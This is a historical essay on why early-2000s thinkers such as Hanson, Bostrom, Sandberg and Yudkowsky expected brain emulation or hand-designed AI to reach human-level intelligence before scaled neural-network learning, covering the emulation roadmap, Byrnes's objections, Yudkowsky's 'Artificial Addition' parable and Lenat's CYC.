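# Why early-2000s thinkers expected brain emulation or hand-built AI, and what deep learning showed about their reasoning

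## What routes to human-level AI were on the table around 2000?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Around 2000, few mainstream AI researchers wrote about how such a machine might be built. Between roughly 1994 and 2012, a small circle of people at the edge of the field described several routes in some detail and argued over which would succeed first. Many of them expected engineers to copy a human brain into software, or expected people to understand intelligence well enough to write it as a program. They also knew about the approach that eventually worked, training large neural networks on large amounts of data, but many of them gave it little weight.

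### A small circle

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would follow if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to write intelligent programs. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argued that machines might overtake people in the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation with Anders Sandberg, a researcher there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought AI should be built by people who understood what they were building. He regularly argued with Hanson, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their long public argument. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power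 by comparing the retina with robot-vision programs that do similar work. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular author, predicted human-level AI by 2030. Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand, finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and then co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

Most of this discussion took place outside universities. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observed that people had discussed greater-than-human machines mainly on Internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by one independent institute. His short list of academic exceptions included Bostrom, Hanson and Moravec. One of the forums was the Extropians mailing list, for people who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Bostrom, Hanson, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky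 as members, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) adds Sandberg. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was also a member, so the group overlapped with the profession. Because these people read and answered one another, when several of them agreed on a forecast, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

The vocabulary of the time suggests how the wider field regarded machines with general abilities. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing a book on such machines under the provisional title "Real AI". He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, as TIME notes, but neither Goertzel nor Legg knew it. The computer scientist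 Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who disliked the narrowing of their field to single tasks such as chess.

By about 2012 neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests by clear margins, and the question of routes looked different from then on.

### Four routes

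Chalmers gave the most compact list: brain emulation, direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the others. He also admitted that each had a record of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment.

Brain emulation means recording the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and building a software model that behaves as the original did. Hanson called the result an upload; it is also called an "em". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, listed three capabilities it would require: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running a model of that size on a computer. They also distinguished a simulation, which reproduces the outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal chain of causes as well. A program that wrote passable letters in the style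 of a dead novelist would be a simulation in their sense, while an emulation would have to produce the letters through the steps that the novelist's own neurons would have taken. Emulation was attractive, and some expected it to come first, because it seemed to require so little understanding of how minds work.

Hand-built AI gets its knowledge or reasoning methods from people who know how they are meant to work. It is the oldest ambition in the field, which took its name from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. In the workshop proposal, quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, John McCarthy allowed that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". By the 1990s the extreme case was CYC, an encyclopedia-like store of facts with a program that drew inferences from them. A team had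 spent over a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb, and Bostrom thought the result was unlikely to persuade any sceptic that superintelligence was near.

Yudkowsky wanted a hand-built AI, but he had no faith in CYC either. His *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) lists the mass entry of "common-sense facts" among the ways to avoid the real problem of finding out how intelligence works. So the label "hand-built AI" covers two rather different projects. One is to write down what a mind knows. The other, which Yudkowsky defended, is to develop a theory of how a mind reasons and then write a program from it.

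On the learning route, the builders supply an initial system and a learning procedure, and the system gets its abilities from experience. Bostrom imagined machines with cameras, microphones and robot limbs that would learn as a child does, from adults and objects around them. He thought this would take fast hardware, the right learning rules and a suitable starting structure for the network. He hoped to get the last two from neuroscience, and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, or about 2012. His version borrowed from the brain without copying any particular brain, so it sits somewhere between emulation and scaled learning, the route that eventually succeeded. In scaled learning, people train a large neural network with a lot of data and computation, and the network acquires abilities that nobody wrote into it.

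Simulated evolution begins with a population of programs, most of them useless. Each program is scored on a test, the better ones are copied with random changes or combined in pairs to make new programs, and the cycle repeats until the computer time runs out. Chalmers argued briefly that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. He may have relied on this route more in person than in print. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him speak in 2009, complained that year on the blog Rationally Speaking that Chalmers expected superhuman AI to arrive "by simulated evolution in a virtual environment".

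The obvious problem with evolving an AI was the computing power it would need. Yudkowsky granted that it would work eventually, but thought it might take a computer the size of the Moon. A reader commented under the essay that he had underestimated how fast evolution works, because combining parts of two good parents searches much faster than mutation alone. Yudkowsky replied that he had judged its speed from the time evolution took on Earth, without any numerical calculation, so the Moon-sized computer was a rough guess from one historical case.

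### How a neural network learns

*They used physics to find patterns in information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) contrasts ordinary software, which works like a recipe, with machine learning, in which a system learns its task from examples. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and usually arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly the first unit's output pushes the second unit up or down. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve to produce its output. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer. The units in between are called "hidden", and nobody assigns them a meaning. The weights determine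 what the network can do, and a network with random weights can do nothing useful.

Someone therefore has to find good weights. For the hidden units this is awkward, because the builders know what the final answer ought to be and have no idea what a unit in the middle ought to be doing. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that gets round the difficulty. First the network computes its outputs for a set of examples. The procedure then measures the total error,

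E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is the actual output of a unit in the last layer, d is the desired output, and the sum runs over all such units and all examples. Next it calculates, for every weight w in the network, the slope ∂E/∂w: how fast the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The slopes are easy to find at the output end. From there the chain rule of calculus carries the calculation back one layer at a time, which explains the name backpropagation. Finally the procedure moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error,

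Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that raising some weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is 0.2, and with ε at 0.1 the procedure lowers that weight by 0.02. It does the same for all the other weights at once, and then starts again.

Nothing in this procedure refers to the subject matter of the task. Rumelhart and his colleagues tested it on two invented family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. They trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts, going through the training set 1,500 times, and it then answered the remaining four correctly. Four questions make a very small test, and the weights were more interesting. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no hint that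 people belong to nations or generations. Yet without anyone programming in these categories, one hidden unit had come to separate the English from the Italians, another responded to a person's generation, and another to the branch of the family.

"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) acknowledged that backpropagation was not a plausible model of how brains learn. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand units, but that training time grew dramatically beyond that. Many researchers lost interest in neural networks during the 1990s.

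### Three kinds of understanding

People on all sides of these debates discussed whether one could build AI "without understanding it". They used "understanding" in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement over routes depends on which sense a speaker meant.

Component understanding is knowing how each small part of a system responds to its inputs. Hanson's example was porting, which means moving software to a new language or type of computer. An engineer who knows exactly what each instruction in an old payroll program does can reproduce the program on a new machine, instruction by instruction, and get the same payslips without learning how it calculates the tax. Hanson thought a brain might be portable in the same way.

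Process understanding is knowing how to run a procedure that produces the system. Dog breeders had it for centuries before anyone knew about genes. They produced sheepdogs by repeatedly mating the best herders and keeping the most promising pups, without knowing what was changing inside the animals.

System understanding is knowing how the finished system produces its behaviour. The payroll program's original author has this, so she can say why each routine is there and what would go wrong if someone removed it.

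Sandberg and Bostrom drew part of this distinction when they separated "detail knowledge" (how a piece of brain is organised and how it responds to signals) from "functional understanding" (why it is organised that way). They argued that people could have all of the first without the second. Learning and evolution require a third kind, process understanding. The table lists the minimum that each route's builders would need to know before the route could succeed.

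| Route | What the builders must understand first | What they can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Components: how neurons and synapses change state in response to their inputs | Why the whole arrangement is intelligent |
| Hand-built AI | The system: how its knowledge and reasoning methods add up to intelligent behaviour | How human brains do the same thing |
| Scaled learning | The process: which networks, data and training procedure keep reducing the error | What the trained weights compute |
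| Simulated evolution | The process: which variations, tests and surroundings favour intelligence | How the winning programs work |

These are minimum requirements. Sandberg and Bostrom said that nobody could achieve emulation without some functional understanding, because researchers need it to decide which data matter and to check whether a model is behaving properly. Using process understanding also requires a way to judge the results. A breeder has to be able to recognise a good sheepdog, and someone who wants to evolve or train an intelligent program needs a score that goes up when the program really gets more intelligent. A route also isn't necessarily close just because it needs only one kind of understanding.

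The builders of a neural network have perfect component understanding from the start, because they chose the formula that every unit follows. But they can infer almost nothing from that formula about what a large network will do after training. Rumelhart and his colleagues could explain their family-tree network because it was tiny, and even then only by examining its weights after training.

Scaled learning produced the strongest AI systems of late 2026. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences dates the start of the change to around 2010 and credits vast amounts of data and an enormous increase in computing power. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Hinton for this work, experimented with a network of 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers. He also tried 100 units, but his computer couldn't handle that many. By 2024 a large language model could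 contain more than a trillion adjustable numbers, at least two billion times as many as Hopfield's network.

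## Why did some expect brain emulation to come first?

Hanson made the most explicit argument for expecting brain emulation to come first. He devoted most of his 1994 essay to the economics of a world full of copied workers, and only a few paragraphs to why he thought such a world was likely. He still held the view in November 2008, when he wrote a blog post, *Emulations Go Foom*, about what he considered the most likely way for machine intelligence to take off.

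Others besides Hanson took emulation seriously. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* describes a conference where emulation was one of the two main pathways discussed, and Sandberg, Chalmers and Kurzweil all spoke about it. Kurzweil took it seriously because he expected brain science to find out how the brain works by about the time computers became fast enough to run one. Hanson, by contrast, thought people could copy a brain without understanding much about how it worked.

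### Hanson's argument, step by step

Hanson wrote the essay as a series of "what if" questions, so the premises need some assembling. They run roughly as follows.

1. Designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face. Hanson's grounds were that the brain is among the most complex systems known, and that progress in understanding it may be slow. In a footnote he called this his impression "from 9 years of A.I. research" and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed.
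2. Computers as powerful as a brain will therefore arrive before anyone can program them with human-level intelligence. Besides the first premise, this rests on hardware continuing to improve and on software lagging behind it. Programmers in 1994 could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. Hanson even suspected that existing hardware might be enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer.
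3. Researchers can find a good-enough model of each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) while still ignorant of the larger organisation. Here Hanson relied on physics and chemistry. Ordinary physical influences are local and finite, and brain states survive small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had proposed that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, which would undermine this premise, but Hanson found the idea "extremely unlikely".
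4. Someone can take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and build a model of the whole from the records. For the feasibility of this he pointed to a 1989 technical report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle.
5. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole model will behave as the original brain did. This is nearly true by definition, since a unit model that spoiled the behaviour of the whole would not count as good enough.

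The result would be software with human-level intelligence whose makers understood only its lowest levels. This explains the comparison with porting software, in which the third premise becomes that neuroscientists can learn the brain's programming language. Hanson later gave the science journalist John Horgan a slightly different version of the comparison, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. One way to get an old program's abilities on a new computer is to watch the program, guess how it works and write something similar. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one so that the old software can run on it.

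Premises 3 to 5 make a reasonable case that emulation is possible, but not that it will come before other kinds of AI. Physics may guarantee that a good model of each unit exists, but Hanson said it "may be hard to find" and didn't estimate when it would be found. If progress in understanding the brain is slow, as he argued in support of the first premise, emulation will be delayed too. He did tell Horgan that the necessary technologies would probably be ready "within roughly a century", and in *The Age of Em* he allowed up to a millennium for a detailed understanding of how individual brain cells handle signals.

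Hanson made the missing comparison in a later blog post, *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* He argued that every route requires people to understand something well enough to build a working replacement for it. Ordinary AI, by which he meant every approach except emulation, has to replace nearly everything useful that a whole brain does. Emulation has to replace only what a brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. Emulation also needs scanners and computers, but simpler cells would mean less detail to scan and smaller computers to run the result. Which comes first therefore depends on whether cells or brains are easier to model, and Hanson bet on cells. His evidence was that the cells handling the first stages of sight and hearing seem to do something fairly simple, as do most cells in other organs.

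Hanson also said he would lose the bet if people found a much simpler solution to intelligence than evolution did, while brain cells proved hard to simplify. The simplest workable substitute for a brain could then be simpler than the simplest workable substitute for a cell, even though a brain itself can't be simpler than its cells. He thought this unlikely, because people do a very wide range of tasks and the artificial systems of the time could do only a few of them.

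### Are brains like software?

Porting works on computers partly because engineers design computers to allow it. A processor has a published list of instructions, and its designers ensure that nothing else about the chip affects what a program does. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, the technology writer Timothy Lee argued that evolution, unlike engineers, does not favor systems that are easy to reason about. He therefore expected the brain to have at least some features that computers could not simulate efficiently.

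Hanson, whom Lee quotes, answered that the brain is a signal processor, and that only a tiny fraction of a signal processor's physical properties matter to the signal. His example was artificial ears, which about 200,000 people had and which engineers had built without a detailed physical simulation of an ear. Lee replied that this was a poor example of porting. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, which is what an ear does. They built a device for a known purpose, and nobody has a comparable specification for the brain.

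Lee was right about the ear, I think most engineers would agree, but Hanson had a better argument than the ear.

Natural selection should favor brains that keep signals separate from everything else going on in a cell, since a brain that malfunctioned whenever its chemistry shifted slightly would be of little use. People still function after a knock on the head or a couple of drinks. This suggests that a brain's function depends on far fewer variables than the brain physically contains, though the number could still be very large.

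Lee's main example was protein folding. He thought that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting many protein shapes with near-laboratory accuracy, so his prediction was wrong. But AlphaFold learned from known structures and didn't simulate the folding step by step, so its success didn't refute his doubts about building up from the parts.

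### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to replace argument by analogy with a list of things to build and test. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Hanson and Merkle both took part, so the roadmap is hardly an independent check on the 1994 essay. Sandberg and Bostrom also claimed less than the essay did. They argued that emulation was feasible and that people could estimate when it might arrive, and they listed AI among the technologies that might overtake it.

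*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) hypothesised that people could emulate a brain with little understanding of the system as a whole. They would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. Higher-level phenomena should then appear on their own. For example, if the brain ties the parts of a concept together by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, a correct model of the neurons and their connections would produce the rhythm even if the modellers had never heard of it.

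Emulating a brain would involve scanning, interpretation and simulation. Technicians would first preserve the brain, cut it into pieces and image each one. Software would then correct distortions in the images, trace each fibre from one image to the next, find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate how each part behaves. A computer would then run the resulting model and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. Sandberg and Bostrom expected simulating the body and its surroundings to take only a small fraction of the computing power.

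They left a difficulty in the second stage unresolved. Electron microscopes can resolve synapses, but they reveal little about a cell's chemical state, and nobody knew how much of a neuron's behaviour researchers could infer from its shape. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a more recent account, puts recording brain activity first among the three capabilities that emulation needs, ahead of reconstructing the wiring.

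Sandberg and Bostrom also listed the assumptions that would have to be true for the plan to work, of which three matter most.

A system has scale separation if its behavior at one level can be predicted without tracking the finer details below it. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer will do by following its bits and ignoring individual electrons. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulent fluids in this respect. They cited an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced sensory decisions. This is evidence against modelling the brain in units much larger than a cell, but it doesn't show whether details smaller than a cell matter.

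Component tractability means that researchers can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately. Simulation tractability means that people could build a computer capable of running the simulation.

Emulation lets its builders use more computing power to make up for some of what they don't understand about the brain. The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. A model near level 1 needs relatively little computing power, but its builders must know what each region of the brain computes. Near level 11, they need an enormous computer, but the only knowledge they need is of physics and chemistry, which scientists understand much better.

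### How much detail, and how much computing?

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9, where the model tracks the states and locations of protein complexes. For levels 4 to 6, the consensus was that a scanner would need to resolve 5×5×50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across or less. A brain of 1.4 litres contains about 10²¹ blocks of that size.

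Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed by multiplication. At level 5, for example, they divided the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments and assumed that each would be updated 10,000 times per second, with about 1,000 arithmetic operations per update. That makes 10²² operations per second. They then extended past trends in computer prices to find the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power. In the table, the earlier year follows the trend for supercomputers and the later one the trend for ordinary computers.

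| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory, in terabytes | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 or 2087 |

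A project with a billion dollars could start 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. But level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4, and the experts at the workshop could not say which of the two was right. In a worked example in 1994, Hanson had assumed 10¹⁵ instructions per second, about a thousandth of the figure for level 4.

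Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because its goal was well defined, whereas for AI nobody had "any clear metric of how far we are from success". This was a fair description of AI in 2008, and it helps to explain why emulation appealed to careful people. They could list the missing technologies, calculate the number of operations required and name intermediate goals, such as emulating a worm, then an insect, then a mouse. But being able to measure the remaining distance to emulation did not mean that it was shorter than the distance to AI.

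The measurements also covered only part of what emulation required. The years in the table are dates for computers, which industry was improving for reasons unrelated to emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom said the technologies specific to emulation, such as scanning large volumes of tissue and working out from an image what a synapse does, were the hardest to forecast, since few researchers worked on them and there was little outside demand for them. They added that it was fairly easy to buy more scanners or computers, but harder to speed up neuroscience with more money.

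Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to require some functional understanding of the brain, but far less than a full account of the mind. It would still require a lot of low-level knowledge. Neuroscientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and they were still finding more. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modelling all the interactions of these chemicals was "probably crucial", because they affect mood, learning and perception.

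### Would brain-inspired AI get there first?

According to one argument, research on emulation would lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone finished an emulation. If neuroscience made the progress that emulation requires, AI engineers could use the same findings. They wouldn't need to reproduce a particular person, so they could borrow a learning rule or a circuit from the brain and ignore the rest.

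Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in their 2008 roadmap that if researchers could simulate the small circuits of the cortex and their learning rules efficiently, the result might serve as a general learning system. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) still held that emulation needed "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", but he had come to expect that it would probably not be first. He thought work on it would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude and distorted emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* later used the same reasoning to warn that a project solving only part of the problem would probably speed up AI and never deliver an emulation.

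Hanson replied in *How Good 99% Brains?* that understanding most of the brain might be of little use. He compared measuring part of a software system by the resources it uses, such as memory and processor time, with measuring it by its lines of code. A part that does one narrow but difficult job can use most of the system's resources while containing very little code. Hanson thought that a brain region's volume corresponds to resources. The regions that neuroscientists understand first are probably those with the least code, so the easiest quarter of the brain by volume might contain one percent of the code or less. By the same reasoning, people could understand 99 percent of the volume and still be a long way from building a machine as useful as a person.

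This answers people who measure progress by the share of the brain already explained, but it depends heavily on the analogy with software and on the assumption that people must understand the brain's "code" before they can replace it. A commenter on the post objected that builders could start with a simple learning architecture and let it learn the complexity from large amounts of data. Hanson could be right that "content matters more than architecture" and brain-inspired AI could still come first, if a machine can learn most of its content.

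### Byrnes's case for reverse engineering

The objection about brain-inspired AI is not an objection to the porting idea itself. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argued against that idea directly in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He had wanted it to be true because an emulation that nobody understood would be hard to modify into something dangerous, and because he thought large numbers of sped-up, well-meaning people in software could help make AI safe.

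His first example is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses while a mother is nursing. The pulses are easy to describe, but researchers took decades to explain how they arise from the individual cells, even though the cells were unusually accessible and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were looking for. In the model that finally worked, published in 2008, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as inputs, and some of the signals spread without passing through synapses.

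In another example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food. New tastes trigger chemical changes lasting three to eight hours in certain neurons. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data from these cells.

Both cases bear on Hanson's third premise. A good model of every unit may exist, but the cases suggest that researchers may find it only by asking what the unit is for. Without that knowledge, Byrnes argued, a team whose simulation misbehaves can't tell which of the thousands of omitted details is responsible. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he likewise argued that measuring and simulating everything below the level of the cell is hopeless, so someone has to understand which details are essential and which are incidental.

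Some of Byrnes's evidence is weaker. He quotes a passage, which he says he had not checked, from the book *The Idea of the Brain*. It concerns the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. According to the passage, decades of work had not fully revealed how the ganglion's limited functions emerge. Sandberg and Bostrom had named the same ganglion as one of the few neural systems with models about as complex as the real thing. Both statements can be true, because a model can reproduce a behaviour that its makers cannot explain. Byrnes's argument needs cases where the reproduction itself fails, so the oxytocin neurons are better evidence for it.

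Byrnes's most general argument concerns Hanson's assumption that the brain has far fewer kinds of component than kinds of circuit, which would make modelling the components the smaller job. Byrnes suspected that the two numbers are similar. The brain has many peculiar cells and synapses, including junctions in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two. People also have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must specify the rest of the body as well, so he doubted that the brain could have more than a few thousand distinct functional circuits. Such a limit would also weaken Hanson's claim that the last one percent of the brain might hide an enormous amount of code, at least for the code that people are born with.

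Byrnes still proposed a route to emulation. It would start by mapping a human brain's connections, as Hanson's route also requires. Researchers would then work out the brain's learning algorithms and fill them with one person's memories and habits from the scan. But people who understood those algorithms could also build brain-like AI without copying anyone. Even if emulations arrived first on this plan, he expected their lead to last a couple of years at most.

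## Why did others think AI had to be designed by people who understood it?

Byrnes concluded in 2023 that nobody could copy a brain without working out what its parts were for. Yudkowsky had been making a broader argument since 2002. He held that people would have to understand how thinking works to build a machine that thinks, and that most plans for avoiding this were wishful thinking. He also feared what a machine that nobody understood might do. He often argued together that such a machine was unlikely to work and that it would be dangerous, but these are separate claims.

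### A mind with many organs

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that intelligence comes from many subsystems rather than one simple principle. These subsystems depend on one another as the organs of a body do, so removing one can make the whole system fail rather than just make it less efficient, as removing the heart kills a person. He took this picture partly from evolutionary psychologists, who thought natural selection had built the mind out of many specialised parts.

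Yudkowsky blamed AI's record of failure on "physics envy", the hope that a single discovery would explain intelligence the way one equation can explain a range of physical events. He said researchers kept picking one feature of human thought, such as its logic or its parallelism, and building a system with that feature and almost nothing else. Early promoters of neural networks had boasted of using the same parallel architecture as the human brain. Yudkowsky replied that they could have claimed an earthworm's brain at most, and that even this would have been wrong.

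Yudkowsky also tried to explain why AI researchers kept going back to the same few tools. Search trees, neural networks and evolutionary programs all work on their own, so a programmer can put one together quickly and use it at once. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written a far more elaborate program, EURISKO, whose rules of thumb could modify themselves. Yudkowsky thought its results were significant, if perhaps mildly exaggerated, but hardly anyone had reused its ideas. He guessed this was because the source code was closed and nobody could rebuild the design in an afternoon.

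He thought neural networks had some use. People could train them, he wrote, on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", which roughly means any problem that a long series of small improvements can solve with the computers at hand. He called this being generic, which he thought was quite different from being general. Because the condition depended on available computing power, it left open how far networks might get on much larger computers.

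Most of the paper sets out an alternative with five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. To show how much happens at the level of concepts, Yudkowsky asked his readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. He reasoned that his mind must have selected shape from everything it associates with triangles, noticed that a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, and turned the triangle into a pyramid. Then it rounded off the edges, because he knew that sharp glass cuts. He thought all this took less than a second, and he could observe almost none of it. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels has no way to carry out any of these steps. Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to imitate a high-level process while leaving out the levels beneath it.

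Yudkowsky said the light bulb was an illustration, not evidence, and the paper reports no working program. Six years later, in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he pointed out another weakness. He recalled that a reader, Emil Gilliam, had asked whether he was keeping too close to the human design, since his plan for an AI had the same levels as his account of a person. Yudkowsky had replied that engineers would find a completely alien mind too hard to understand while they were building it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse. He wrote that people who really understand something can usually rearrange it, while people who don't understand flight suppose "that a flying machine needs feathers". By that standard, his paper had relied on imitating the human mind, even though it argued that designers had to understand the AI they were building.

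Yudkowsky wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" for "Real AI", a book Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel was also trying to build a mind out of many parts. His system, Novamente, kept its knowledge in a large network of nodes and links, with numbers showing how likely each item was to be true and how much attention it deserved. Several methods shared this network, including one that drew uncertain inferences, one that evolved small programs, and one that decided what the system should spend its time on. Used alone, each method soon faces more possibilities than any computer can check. Goertzel bet that when one method got stuck, the others could help. An inference might guide the evolutionary search, and a program found by that search might supply new facts to reason from.

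The design met Yudkowsky's objection to projects with only one idea. Novamente controlled virtual pets that learned tricks in simulated worlds, and in 2008 Goertzel released much of the work as the open-source project OpenCog. The design never came close to producing human-level AI. Few people worked on integrated designs, and they had little money, so this failure doesn't prove that such designs can't work. But nobody had a theory of which parts a mind needs or how they should fit together, so a builder whose system performed badly couldn't tell whether it had the wrong parts, too few parts, or too small a computer.

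### The people who could not explain addition

The 2002 paper also contains a first version of Yudkowsky's best-known argument that AI's designers must understand it. A computer chip adds two 32-bit numbers by combining their bits under a few local rules. A team that didn't know the rules could try to store every answer instead. Each number can take 2³² values, so the table would need 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, or about eighteen billion billion.

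In *Artificial Addition* (2007), he expanded this into a parable about a world where people are born able to add but have no idea how they do it. Experts have typed tables of sums into their calculators, but only for numbers up to a hundred, so two hundred plus two hundred gives an error message. Leading experts think it will take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

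People in this world propose many ways to build a machine that adds, but nobody sets out to discover what addition is. Some want to type in more sums. Others want a machine that learns the relations between numbers by looking at apples, as children do, or by reading about them on the Web. Some would evolve an adding machine, and others would scan a brain. Some are waiting for computers as powerful as a brain, which they expect between 4:00 and 4:30 on a particular morning in April 2031. One person wants to train a neural network that will do arithmetic without its creators ever understanding how, and another thinks addition requires quantum physics.

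Yudkowsky concluded that when the basic problem is ignorance, "clever strategies for bypassing your ignorance lead to shooting yourself in the foot". He compared people who planned to build AI without understanding it to a blindfolded man who keeps shooting at a distant target and insists that nobody can prove the next shot will miss.

Yudkowsky also had a real case in mind. Suppose a burglar alarm goes off. The owner thinks there was probably a burglar, then hears that there was a small earthquake and changes her mind. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows, so AI researchers invented dozens of special logics to allow such reversals. The computer scientist Judea Pearl instead used probabilities arranged in a network of causes and effects. Say that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, independently, and that either one always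 sets off the alarm and nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. An earthquake fully explains the alarm, so news of one brings the chance back down to 0.1 percent without any special rule. Yudkowsky's point was that before people had this insight, they could only keep patching the logic.

Pearl's work is good evidence that one insight can replace a lot of patching, but it can't show that intelligence as a whole is that kind of problem, which is an assumption of the parable. Addition has a short, exact rule. Yudkowsky had argued in 2002 that intelligence has no such rule, and he admitted then that the analogy was partly unfair. Even if the imagined researchers would run into the difficulties he described, he wrote, this didn't prove that real AI researchers were in trouble for the same reason.

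Hanson raised a related doubt in the comments under *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He wrote that some systems are just "a mass of details" and that nobody can master them without mastering the details. He thought people who count on future insights should therefore ask how often such insights come along and how many they would need. Yudkowsky correctly replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them in reasonable time, but anyone making a forecast has to answer both.

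The analogy of the blindfolded man also leaves out the feedback that makes training work. Someone who trains a neural network doesn't know in advance which weights will do the job, so in that sense she is shooting blind. But after each attempt, backpropagation computes how to change the weights to reduce the error. With enough of these corrections, she can find weights that work, even if only a tiny fraction of the possible weights would.

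### Lenat's bet on typing it in

The calculators full of typed-in sums are a caricature of CYC, which Lenat began in 1984, and his argument for it was better than the caricature suggests. The expert systems of the time used a few hundred or a few thousand rules to reproduce a specialist's judgement, and they made absurd mistakes outside their specialty. Lenat liked to say that a program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a description of a rusty car, would conclude that the car had measles. The program lacked knowledge that people don't bother to write down, such as that cars aren't alive.

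Lenat thought that people and machines learn only at the edge of what they already know. A reader who knew nothing about the world, for example, couldn't make sense of even a simple newspaper story. So he concluded that people would have to enter CYC's first few million facts and rules by hand, in a formal language the program could reason with. He expected that after about a decade CYC would know enough to learn on its own by reading.

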